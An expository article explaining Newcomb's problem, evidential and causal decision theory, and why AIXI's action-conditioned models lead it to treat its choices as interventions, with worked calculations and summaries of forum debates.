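# Why AIXI-style agents treat their choices as interventions, and how causal and evidential decision theory extend to sequences of choices

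## Newcomb's problem and two ways to weigh an action

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Some actions are evidence about facts they cannot change, and the rule does not specify whether the probabilities should reflect that evidence. Evidential decision theory (EDT) includes it, while causal decision theory (CDT) excludes it and counts only what the action would cause.

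Anyone who formally models an intelligent agent has to answer this question, even if they don't mean to. One such model is AIXI, an idealised learning agent whose models of the world take its actions as inputs and predict only its perceptions.

### Agents inside and outside their environment

In models of this kind, the agent repeatedly takes an action and receives a percept from the environment. A percept is an observation together with a reward or utility, a number for how good the result is for the agent. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps each history to the next action. A one-shot problem has only one action a and one percept e, with utility u(e).

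A chess program fits the loop well. It moves, the opponent replies, and the board holds no information about the program beyond its moves. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call such an agent dualistic, meaning that it is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. A physicalistic agent is part of its environment, so facts about the environment can influence what it does as well as what it perceives. Their example is someone who looks at cat pictures online to procrastinate, which may also be a sign that the air in the room has gone bad.

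For a dualistic agent, the modeller supplies a probability P_a(e) for each action a and percept e, and the agent chooses the action that maximises the sum of P_a(e) · u(e) over all percepts. For a physicalistic agent, it is not obvious what P_a should be. Newcomb's problem is the standard example in which the choice of P_a changes which action is best.

### The two boxes

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this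 but not which forecast the predictor made.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Dominance reasoning favors taking both boxes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and the agent's choice can't change that, so taking both pays $1,000 more in either column of the table. Expected value favors taking one box because the predictor is nearly always right. An agent that takes one box should expect to find $1,000,000, while an agent that takes both should expect to find $1,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* treats the problem as a conflict between these two principles, and *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) still introduces it that way.

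According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Howard Sobel holds that even a perfect predictor would not settle the argument. With such a predictor, an agent that takes one box gets a million and an agent that takes both gets a thousand. But the agent that takes one box and finds the million would still have done better by taking both.

Decision theorists agree more about what to do beforehand. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that an agent who could commit itself before facing the boxes would commit to taking one, so CDT's advice to take both is poor from that earlier standpoint. A causal decision theorist can accept this and hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the disposition helps cause the forecast, but irrational to take only one when the time comes. Whether the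 one-boxers' greater wealth counts against this position is a separate dispute.

Philosophers remain split on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.03% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.19% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. Decision theorists lean much more strongly towards two boxes, with 73% for two and 21% for one, according to a forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Only 48 decision theorists are included, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

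### One graph and two calculations

The disagreement comes down to a single term in a formula. Picture three nodes: a hidden state s, the action a and the percept e. The hidden state is a fact that the agent cannot see, here whether the opaque box is full or empty. One arrow runs from s to a and another from s to e, because the hidden state may influence both. A third arrow runs from a to e. Multiplying the probability of each node, given the nodes that point to it, yields the probability of the whole situation:

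P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

Here P(s) is the agent's belief about the box before it considers any particular action. The middle factor, P(a | s), reflects the predictor's accuracy, because if the box is full, the agent is very likely to take only that box. The last factor is the payoff table.

Now suppose that someone sets the action from outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(a), and his rule for computing the result is to delete the factor that describes where the action comes from:

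P(s, e | do(a)) = P(s) · P(e | s, a)

Intervening on the action removes the arrow from s to a in the graph. The action still has its effects, but it is no longer evidence about its causes. Similarly, if you push a barometer's needle with your finger, you can no longer infer the weather from its position.

Ordinary conditioning deletes nothing. An agent that conditions on its action keeps the factor P(a | s) and uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief about the hidden state:

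P(s | a) = P(a | s) · P(s) / P(a)

The two decision theories then differ only in the weight that they put on each hidden state:

EDT: choose the action that maximises Σ_e u(e) · Σ_s P(e | s, a) · P(s | a)

CDT: choose the action that maximises Σ_e u(e) · Σ_s P(e | s, a) · P(s)

This formulation of CDT, one of several, follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms. It separates the factors an agent can influence from those it cannot, and averages over the latter using their unconditional probabilities. Defenders of CDT say that an action under the agent's control should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action does not affect. Defenders of EDT reply that if the action is more likely under one hidden state than another, it is evidence about the hidden state, and ignoring evidence is a mistake.

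*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes the data each calculation would need. For EDT, it is enough to observe what similar agents chose when they faced the boxes and what they got. For CDT, an experimenter would have to run a randomised trial, assigning the choices in a way that the predictor could not foresee. The one-boxers are rich in the observational data, but the two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead on average in the trial, because the assignment has broken the link between choice and forecast.

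An arrow from the box to the action is not literally causal, because the box's contents do not influence the agent's choice. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also give a graph with a node for the agent's predisposition, which influences both the choice and the forecast. Intervening on the action removes the predisposition's influence on it and does not change the forecast, so CDT gives the same answer as before. The graph with three nodes is sufficient for the arithmetic.

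The formulas also differ in whether they require the agent to assign a probability to its own action. EDT's does, because it divides by P(a), so P(a) cannot be zero. Everitt and colleagues therefore require their model to give every action a nonzero probability, which rules out a strictly perfect predictor. CDT's formula does not use P(a). Isaac Levi argues that a deliberating agent has no degrees of belief about what it will do, and he rejects EDT on those grounds, along with versions of CDT that allow such beliefs. James Joyce replies that a deliberating agent may reasonably have them, but that CDT can do without them.

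### The arithmetic

Everitt and colleagues start from an even chance that the box is full and give the predictor an error rate ε. Take ε = 0.01 and count each dollar as one unit of utility. When the box is full, the agent takes one box with probability 0.99; when it is empty, the agent takes both with probability 0.99. Bayes' rule gives

P(full | one box) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99

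and, by the same steps, P(full | both boxes) = 0.01. CDT leaves the probability of a full box at 0.5 whichever action the agent considers.

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| CDT | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

So an EDT agent takes one box and a CDT agent takes both. (The running text of the paper prints 500,500 for the last figure. That is a slip: the paper's own formula and a later table give 501,000.)

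CDT's preference for taking both boxes does not depend on the numbers chosen for the example. If the agent initially believes that the box is full with probability q, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever the values of q and the error rate.

EDT's preference does depend on the error rate, but only barely. One box wins when

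(1 − ε) × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + ε × 1,000,000

which simplifies to ε < 0.4995. A predictor that errs 49.95% of the time leaves the two options level, and anything better tips EDT towards one box. This is because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. If it could hold only $2,000, the same calculation would require a predictor that is right more than three times in four.

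If the stakes are high enough, the two theories recommend different actions even when the predictor is only modestly better than chance. This makes the problem more realistic, because many people predict one another that well, though nobody has met a near-perfect predictor of human choices. Everitt and colleagues mention employers who judge whether an applicant is trustworthy and parents who guess what their children are up to. They add that a predictor with access to an AI system's source code could be far more accurate than these people.

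### The kitten

The toxoplasmosis problem is a case against EDT, whereas Newcomb's problem on its own might seem to favor EDT for anyone who wants to be rich. In an imaginary world, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. Someone hands the agent a kitten, and the agent must decide whether to pet it. Petting the kitten is pleasant and does not cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it.

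Everitt and colleagues give petting the kitten a utility of 1 and having the parasite a utility of −10. Half the population has the parasite. Infected people pet the kitten with probability 0.8, and healthy people with probability 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection is 0.8 for an agent that pets and 0.2 for one that refrains.

For EDT, petting the kitten is worth 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting it is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the EDT agent does not pet it. For CDT, the probability of infection is 0.5 either way. Petting is then worth 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and not petting is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5, so the CDT agent pets the kitten.

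Here CDT looks right. Leaving the kitten alone doesn't cure anyone, so the EDT agent gives up a small pleasure only to avoid bad news. But the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. In both, one action is better whatever the hidden state is, but taking it is a sign of the worse state. Someone who wants to take one box and also pet the kitten needs a reason to treat the cases differently, and neither formula provides one.

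Some defenders of EDT deny that it forbids petting. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed their reply, called the tickle defence. Suppose the parasite works by making its host want to pet cats, and the agent can feel whether it has this urge. The urge is evidence about infection. Once the agent has taken it into account, petting the kitten gives no further evidence about infection, so P(s | a, urge) = P(s | urge). EDT then agrees with CDT, and the agent pets the kitten.

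One drawback of the defence is that it leads EDT to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where Eells has the agent's own beliefs and desires play the part of the urge. Another is that it assumes the agent knows its beliefs and desires and how they produce its choices, which it may not. If the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does, the action can still give the agent new evidence about the prediction, and EDT and CDT can still disagree. In the worked examples above, the two theories recommend different actions because the agent has no such inner evidence.

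Both theories can use the dualistic formula, the sum of P_a(e) · u(e). EDT sets P_a(e) to P(e | a), and CDT sets it to P(e | do(a)). A modeller who supplies P_a directly, as is usual for a dualistic agent, doesn't have to specify which one it is. A reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether they describe agents that chose their own actions or agents whose actions someone else set.

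## Why AIXI's model treats an action as an intervention

AIXI is a dualistic agent that learns its own P_a from experience. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a definition of ideal intelligence, an agent that could cope with any environment a computer program could generate. As Hutter explains in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), AIXI combines two older theories. It plans using sequential decision theory, a method for choosing the best actions when the agent already knows how likely each percept is. It learns how its environment works using Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts a sequence from an unknown source by averaging over all the programs that could have produced it, with more weight on the shorter ones.

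Wyeth and Hutter note in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that people often compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and doesn't suppose that the game is also computing the player's thoughts. AIXI's learning and planning rules don't mention interventions, but AIXI treats its choices as interventions because of the kind of model it learns.

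### Programs that read actions

Each of AIXI's hypotheses about its environment is a program. Hutter pictures the agent and the environment as two machines joined by two tapes. In each cycle, the agent writes an action on the first tape for the environment to read, and the environment then writes a percept on the second tape for the agent to read. Each machine also does its calculations on a work tape that the other cannot read. An environment program can therefore respond to the agent's actions but cannot read the calculations that led to them.

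The order of reading and writing means that a percept may depend only on actions the agent has already taken. Hutter calls this property chronological. To write it down, let ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) be the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. For two steps, the condition is

Σ_e₂ ν(e₁e₂ ‖ a₁a₂) = ν(e₁ ‖ a₁)

The right-hand side does not contain a₂, so the agent's second action doesn't affect the probability of the first percept. With ordinary conditional probability, a later event can be evidence about an earlier one. If you see someone carrying an umbrella in the afternoon, you can infer that the morning's forecast was probably for rain. The double bar rules out this kind of inference from an action to an earlier percept. The actions to its right are settings, like the position of a dial, rather than events with their own probabilities.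 In Hutter's notation, too, the actions are "always conditions".

A model of this kind is an action-conditioned model. (The AIXI literature uses the term "chronological semimeasure". The "semi" allows for programs that stop producing percepts at some point, in which case the left-hand side can be smaller than the right.)

An action-conditioned model gives probabilities for percepts given each action but none for the actions themselves, so it is not a probability distribution over whole histories. With two possible actions and a single step, the percept probabilities add up to 1 for each action, and so to 2 over all pairs of action and percept. A proper distribution also needs probabilities for the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter show that any will do. Whether every action is equally likely or the probabilities follow some other rule, conditioning on the action recovers the original percept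 probabilities. The model is therefore equally compatible with every account of where the actions come from, and it does not contain the P(a) that EDT's formula divides by.

### The mixture and the plan

AIXI doesn't know which program is running its environment, so it starts with all of them. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long gets the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(q)). One that is ten bits longer than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. To find out how plausible some percepts are, given some actions, AIXI adds up the weights of the programs that would turn those actions into those percepts:

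ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over every program q that outputs e₁…eₜ on reading a₁…aₜ

Up to a constant factor, this is the same as a weighted average of environments that may themselves be random:

ξ(percepts ‖ actions) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(percepts ‖ actions)

The average is called a mixture. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) proves that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so the agent can plan with ξ as it would with a single known environment. In particular, ξ is chronological because every ν is.

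AIXI's value for the rest of its life, over m steps, is

max_a₁ Σ_e₁ max_a₂ Σ_e₂ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (r₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

where r₁ to rₘ are the rewards contained in the percepts. AIXI takes the first action that achieves this maximum, observes the percept, and repeats the calculation for the remaining steps. The formula has a maximum over actions because the agent gets to pick them, and a sum over percepts because it doesn't get to pick those.

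The maximisations over actions and the sums over percepts have to alternate in the order in which the actions and percepts occur. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin, shows the agent the result, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent then names it correctly. With the maximum over the second action inside the sum over the first percept, the agent can give a different answer for each result, so its expected reward is 1. If both maximisations came first, the agent would have to choose its answer before seeing the result, and its expected reward would be ½. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) likens the alternation to minimax, the method by which a chess program assumes the best move for each side in turn.

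At the last step, a single maximum and a single sum remain. AIXI then chooses the action a that maximises

Σ_e r(e) · ξ(e | h, a)

where h is the history so far and r(e) is the reward in percept e. This is the dualistic agent's formula, with the mixture's prediction in the place of P_a(e).

AIXI is incomputable because no algorithm can work out what every program would eventually output, so working approximations average over a much smaller class of models. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes an approximation that mixes models that predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent symbols. The argument below depends on how the models treat actions, so it applies to a small mixture of action-conditioned models as much as to AIXI.

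### What moves the weights

After a history h, Bayes' rule gives each environment the weight

w_ν(h) = w_ν · ν(past percepts ‖ past actions) / ξ(past percepts ‖ past actions)

The numerator is the prior weight times the probability that the environment gave to the percepts that in fact arrived. The denominator is the same for every environment and makes the weights add up to 1. Neither contains a factor for how likely the actions were. The prediction for the next percept is then

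ξ(e | h, a) = Σ_ν w_ν(h) · ν(e | h, a)

The action under consideration, a, appears in each environment's predictions but not in the environments' weights, so AIXI's beliefs about which environment it is in stay the same whichever action it considers.

An agent faces a button and a light. In environment A, the light comes on with probability 0.9 if the agent presses the button and 0.2 if it doesn't. In environment B, the probability is 0.5 either way. The two environments start with equal weight. If the agent presses the button and the light comes on, the weights become 0.9/1.4 ≈ 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. If the agent doesn't press the button and the light comes on, they become 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for A and 0.71 for B. So past actions greatly affect what the agent infers from the light. But after the agent acts and before the light responds, both weights are still 0.5, whether or not it pressed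 the button.

When the environments are deterministic programs, learning is simpler still. A program that would have produced a percept other than the one observed is permanently ruled out, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. *AIXIjs* presents the Bayesian update as a generalisation of Karl Popper's picture of science, in which people propose conjectures and experience refutes them. An unexpected action by the agent never rules out a program, because the programs don't predict actions.

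Hutter uses this in showing that ξ's predictions approach those of the true environment. The argument is nearly the same as for a learner that only watches, because the actions are "pure spectators" in it. (They stop being spectators once one asks how much reward the agent will collect, where a bad early action can do permanent harm.)

### Why conditioning and intervening agree

Saying that AIXI treats its action as an intervention might still seem unfair, because an intervention deletes the factor that describes where an action comes from, and AIXI's model never had such a factor. To make the comparison, one has to add that factor to the model.

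Take a joint model, which gives probabilities to actions and percepts alike. Build it from an unknown environment ν with prior weight w_ν and an unknown policy π with prior weight ω_π, where a policy may now randomise. The policy produces each action from the history so far, and the environment produces each percept from the history and the latest action. Assume that the two priors are independent, so that the weight of a pair is the product w_ν · ω_π. The probability of a pair together with a history h and a next action a is then

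w_ν · ν(past percepts ‖ past actions) · ω_π · π(past actions ‖ past percepts) · π(a | h)

To find out what the action indicates about the environment, add this up over all policies. The first two factors don't involve π, so they come out in front of the sum:

w_ν · ν(past percepts ‖ past actions) · C(h, a)

Here C(h, a) = Σ_π ω_π · π(past actions ‖ past percepts) · π(a | h), the total probability that the policies give to the agent's actions. It does not depend on ν. Conditioning on h and a means dividing by the sum of the same expression over all environments. C(h, a) is in every term of that sum as well as in the numerator, so it cancels:

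P(ν | h, a) = w_ν · ν(past percepts ‖ past actions) / Σ_ν′ w_ν′ · ν′(past percepts ‖ past actions) = w_ν(h)

These are AIXI's weights, so an agent that conditions on its next action in this joint model predicts the next percept exactly as AIXI does.

Now intervene instead. The do-operator deletes the factor π(a | h). What remains of the policy's contribution covers only the past actions, and it cancels for the same reason. The weights are again w_ν(h), so

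P(e | h, a) = P(e | h, do(a)) = ξ(e | h, a)

The only other requirement is that C(h, a) isn't zero, which holds as long as some policy in the prior might take the action. Wyeth and Hutter do the same factoring with universal priors over both environments and policies, and recover AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. They add that Self-AIXI, a more recent agent that is uncertain about its own policy, makes the same independence assumption.

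In the three-node graph for Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is now the environment. Independence means that no arrow runs from the hidden state to the action, so an intervention on the action has no arrow to delete.

Newcomb's problem shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the environment is either a full box or an empty one, and the policy is either one-boxing or two-boxing. Each policy does the opposite 1% of the time. The table compares a prior that treats the environment and policy as independent with one that always pairs the full box with the one-boxing policy.

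| | Independent prior | Paired prior |
|---|---|---|
| Full box, one-boxing policy | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Full box, two-boxing policy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Empty box, one-boxing policy | 0.25 | 0 |
| Empty box, two-boxing policy | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a full box, conditional on taking one | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Chance of a full box, conditional on taking both | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a full box under do(a), for either action | 0.5 | 0.5 |

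The paired prior models a reliable predictor, so EDT and CDT differ. They agree under the independent prior because it makes the agent certain that its way of choosing has nothing to do with what is in the box.

Other designers of learning agents have started from something like the paired prior and added a rule to remove the evidence that actions provide. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) describes an agent with a mixture of candidate systems, each of which assigns probabilities to actions as well as observations. Under ordinary conditioning, the agent's own actions would change the weights of these systems. The paper's update rule instead treats past actions as interventions "by dropping the evidence they provide". *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) reaches a similar rule, in which only observations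 change the agent's beliefs, and notes that applying it requires knowing the causal structure of the model. AIXI gets the same result without a causal structure, because actions provide no such evidence in its models.

### An action from outside physics

An online forum discussion of AIXI supplied a more physical picture. Suppose that AIXI runs on a computer inside a universe, and that a short program P computes that universe's physics. P alone can't serve as AIXI's hypothesis, because it doesn't read actions from a tape. One participant suggested that the simplest program to fit AIXI's experience would be P with extra code that overwrites the state of the universe at AIXI's output port with the action on the tape. That code implements do(a), because it cuts the output port off from its physical causes and sets it from outside.

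Another participant replied that AIXI could study its own hardware and, with enough evidence, should come to favour a program that computes the output port's behaviour from physics, without the extra code. But such a program ignores the actions on the tape, so it predicts the same percepts whatever AIXI does and adds the same amount to the value of every action. Even if AIXI gives this program a great deal of weight, its choice depends only on programs whose predictions vary with the actions on the tape.

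This is one version of the wider complaint, made by Bensinger (2014) in *The Problem with AIXI*, that the agent as a whole is missing from its own hypothesis space. A commenter on the post went further, saying that AIXI believes it stands outside the world and is "structurally unable to believe otherwise". Another thought the complaint went too far, since the hypotheses are programs that can model entire universes, including ones without the agent. Both are partly right. An environment program may contain computers, brains and even near-copies of AIXI, but the action on the tape can be linked to them only by affecting them.

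### Two boxes at any weight

In Newcomb's problem, AIXI could have two hypotheses, that the opaque box is full and that it is empty. It may have a lot of evidence about which is true, for example from reading the predictor's notes or watching other agents like itself open their boxes. AIXI uses all of this evidence to update its weights on the two hypotheses before it chooses.

| Weight on a full box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
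|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in every row, as it is for CDT. AIXI always compares values within a row because its weights are the same for both actions. The EDT agent with the 99% predictor moves to a different row when it considers a different action, so it compares $990,000 for taking one box, from the top row, with $11,000 for taking both, from the bottom row.

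If AIXI has learned that the predictor expects agents like it to take both boxes, it will be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, take both, and get only the $1,000 it expected. (No hypothesis can contain an exact predictor of AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, but a good approximate predictor is enough for Newcomb's problem.) This result depends on AIXI having only these two hypotheses, and it can change if AIXI also considers programs in which the payoff depends directly on the action.

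### A causal theory or a neutral one

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal" and contrast it with one of their own that leads to a form of evidential reasoning. The calculations above also support classing AIXI as a causal decision theorist, because its prediction matches the one that an intervention would give for every history and every action.

On another reading, AIXI is neither causal nor evidential. It uses the dualistic agent's formula, which Everitt and colleagues call Savage decision theory after the statistician Leonard Savage. They argue that this theory can't properly express Newcomb's problem until someone specifies P_a, and that this choice determines whether the agent acts causally, evidentially or in some other way. On this reading, AIXI takes both boxes because its model treats its choice and the box's contents as uncorrelated. An evidential decision theorist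 who believed the same would also take both boxes.

Changing AIXI's model while keeping its planning formula helps separate the readings. Wyeth and Hutter do this with joint AIXI, which learns a joint model of actions and percepts, and they find that it reasons evidentially. The alternating maximum and sum therefore can't be what makes AIXI causal. The neutral reading is right about the planning formula, and also right that AIXI, unlike a causal decision theorist in Newcomb's problem, never recognises that its choice is evidence about the box and then sets that evidence aside. As Everitt and colleagues point out, the do-operator needs a causal graph. AIXI doesn't have one, so whoever does the derivation above has to supply it.

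But the mixture is as much a part of AIXI as the planning formula, and it supports the causal reading. An evidential decision theorist who initially thought the predictor was a fraud could watch it succeed a thousand times and come to see its own choice as evidence about the prediction. AIXI could never reach that conclusion from the same games, because none of its hypotheses can express it. It can learn that a percept varies with its action only through programs that read the action and respond, so it treats every dependence on its action as an effect of the action. An agent built this way can fairly be called a causal decision theorist, though the reason is its model and not a rule about evidence.

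Forum users argued over the same question years ago. One complained that nobody could implement CDT, because it evaluates choices with a "causal probability function", separate from the agent's ordinary beliefs, and its defenders don't agree on what that function is. Another offered AIXI as a counterexample, since it has an exact definition and looks like CDT. The first user allowed that this might be right, but noted that Hutter's decision theory goes back to work from 1957, well before CDT, and that CDT is general enough to include almost anything. Even EDT is a case of CDT if the causal function is set equal to the agent's ordinary beliefs. With independent priors, the two functions are equal for AIXI, so the argument that makes AIXI an instance of CDT also makes it an instance of EDT.

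A later thread shows that a small change in assumptions can reverse the result. One participant argued that AIXI would take one box, assuming that its programs have no inputs and print whole histories, including the actions. Programs that print "one box" next to a full box would then fit the predictor's record best, and conditioning on the action would select them. Another participant objected that in Hutter's definition the programs read the actions and print only the percepts. The first accepted the correction but not the conclusion that AIXI must take both boxes, because a program that reads the action can still be written to make the box's contents match it.

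## When AIXI takes both boxes and when it takes one

AIXI takes both boxes if all of its programs determine the contents of the opaque box without reading AIXI's choice. But some programs read the choice first, and a small weight on those programs is enough to make AIXI take one box.

### A payoff that follows the action

Suppose a program shows the agent two closed boxes and reads the agent's action from the tape. It computes the opaque box's contents only after reading the action, although in the world it describes, the predictor filled the box yesterday. The program then prints a percept containing $1,000,000 if the agent took one box, or $1,000 if it took both.

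The chronological condition allows this because it only prevents an action from affecting earlier percepts, and the agent doesn't perceive the contents of the box until after it has chosen. The condition restricts the order of actions and percepts on the tapes, not the order of events in the world. An action can therefore affect something that happened long ago, as long as the agent hasn't perceived it yet.

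This no longer works if the agent sees the contents before choosing. The program then has to print "full" or "empty" before it reads the action, so it can't make the contents match the action. It could still make a visible million vanish when the agent reaches for both boxes, but that wouldn't be a prediction. Watching a recording of the predictor filling the box would have the same effect as looking inside.

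One forum user suggested turning AIXI into a strict causal decision theorist by excluding programs that read an action before printing the percept of the same cycle. In Hutter's version, the action comes first in each cycle, so this rule would also exclude a program in which pressing a button turns on a light. A narrower rule would have to identify which percepts contain information about the past, and AIXI's definition doesn't distinguish them from other percepts.

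### One part in a thousand

How much weight does the action-reading program need? (The arithmetic here and in the rest of the discussion of AIXI is this reference's own.) Let p be the weight on "the payoff follows the action", and let the remaining weight be on programs in which the contents are fixed. Among those programs, let q be the share in which the box is full. The two choices are then worth

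One box: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × 1,000,000

Both boxes: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × (q × 1,000,000 + 1,000)

The terms containing q cancel when we subtract the second line from the first, which leaves

p × 1,000,000 − 1,000

Taking one box is better once p, the probability that AIXI's choice affects the contents, exceeds 0.001. AIXI can be 99.8% sure that its choice makes no difference and still take one box, because the remaining 0.2% chance is worth $2,000 in expectation and the transparent box holds only $1,000. The threshold is the same whether AIXI thinks a box with fixed contents is probably full or probably empty.

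The predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. If the action-reading program fails to match the contents to the choice with probability ε, the threshold becomes 0.001 / (1 − 2ε). That is about 0.00102 for a 1% error rate and 0.002 for a 25% error rate.

AIXI's prior weights depend on program length, so we can also express the threshold in bits. Suppose the only alternative to the action-reading program is one in which the opaque box is always empty. If the action-reading program is k bits longer, it has 2^(−k) times the alternative's weight, so p = 1 / (1 + 2^k).

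| Extra length of the action-reading program | Its weight p | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 5 bits | 0.0303 | $29,303 |
| 9 bits | 0.00195 | $949 |
| 10 bits | 0.00098 | −$24 |

So the action-reading program can be up to nine bits longer than the other program. Higher stakes raise this limit, but not by much. If the opaque box could hold a billion dollars, the limit would be 19 bits.

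Nine bits is very little, because switching from one universal programming language to another can easily change the difference in length between two programs by more than that. AIXI's definition doesn't specify the language, so an AIXI with no experience might take one box or both depending on the language used, which has nothing to do with decision theory.

### Playing again

If AIXI always takes both boxes, it can't learn from experience whether the always-empty program or the action-reading program is right. Each predicts that taking both boxes will pay $1,000. Only percepts change the programs' weights, so the ratio between these two weights stays the same however many rounds AIXI plays. (A program in which the box is always full is ruled out after the first round.) The two programs' predictions differ only if AIXI takes one box, in which case the always-empty program predicts $0 and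 the action-reading program predicts $1,000,000.

AIXI plans ahead, so it can choose to run this test. Suppose that N rounds remain and that AIXI values a dollar equally in every round. If it takes one box now and finds a million, it can take one box in every later round too. If it finds nothing, it has lost $1,000 and can take both boxes from then on. The two plans are worth

Test now: p × N × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × (N − 1) × 1,000

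Never test: N × 1,000

Testing is better when p exceeds 1 / (999N + 1), or about 0.001/N. With 1,000 rounds left, this threshold is about one in a million, so testing is better even if the action-reading program is 19 bits longer than its rival.

If AIXI considers only these two programs, it runs the test in the first round or never. Its weights don't change while it takes both boxes, and the threshold for testing rises as the rounds run out, so a test that isn't worthwhile in the first round won't become worthwhile later.

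### When the predictor copies the last choice

In the repeated game above, each forecast matches the choice made in the same round. In a different game, the predictor checks the agent's record and forecasts that the agent will repeat its last choice. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 in that round but puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box. A causal decision theorist who knows this will take one box in every round except the last, because each choice causes the next forecast. AIXI can learn this too, since any percept may depend on earlier actions.

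So when an agent learns to take one box in a repeated game, we can infer little about its decision theory unless we know how the predictor works. An agent that takes one box every time can't tell the copying predictor from one that foresees its choices, because both keep the box full. If it switches to taking both, the copying predictor will still have filled the box and the agent gets $1,001,000, while a predictor that foresees the switch will have left the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

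In the last round, AIXI faces the original problem again. If it has taken one box until then, a copying predictor will have filled the box whatever AIXI does now. The earlier calculation applies with q = 1, so AIXI takes one box only if it gives a weight of more than 0.001 to programs in which the payoff follows that round's choice.

### The cost of an exception

Users of an online forum argued about whether AIXI would ever give the action-reading program that much weight. Those who thought it would take one box appealed to repeated play. For AIXI, they said, Newcomb's problem is just setting a bit and getting a reward, and even a toy learning agent would find out which setting gives more reward. They also argued that AIXI assumes nothing in advance about what it controls, so it could learn that it controls the contents of a box in the same way that it has to learn that it controls a robot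 arm.

The other side replied that this changes the problem. In Newcomb's problem the agent knows beforehand that the contents are already settled, so AIXI would need evidence of this too. One participant proposed letting AIXI watch the predictor correctly forecast the choices of 1,000 other agents while AIXI's own two boxes stayed untouched in full view. Everything AIXI had learned about boxes and predictors by then would fit a simple physics in which closed boxes keep their contents. A program that made an exception for AIXI's box, settling its contents only after reading an action from the tape, would need an extra clause that explained nothing AIXI had seen so far.

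In the 1,000 games, every forecast matches the player's choice. A program that listed the forecasts and choices separately could need up to 1,000 more bits than one that linked them, so AIXI would learn the link. But AIXI receives the other players' choices as percepts, and a program can compute both a player's choice and the forecast from facts about that player. AIXI's own choice comes from the tape, so the program can't compute it from the same facts. The link AIXI learns from watching others therefore doesn't automatically extend to its own choice.

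Supporters of one-boxing proposed ways to extend the program without making it much longer. One argued that if the universe is deterministic, an agent that acts differently must have had a different past, and a predictor who studied that past could have known what the agent would do. A program could represent this by writing AIXI's action into the initial state of its universe and letting both the choice and the forecast follow from it. But AIXI's earlier percepts can't depend on that part of the initial state, so the program has to let the predictor see something about the past that never reaches AIXI, and this makes the program longer.

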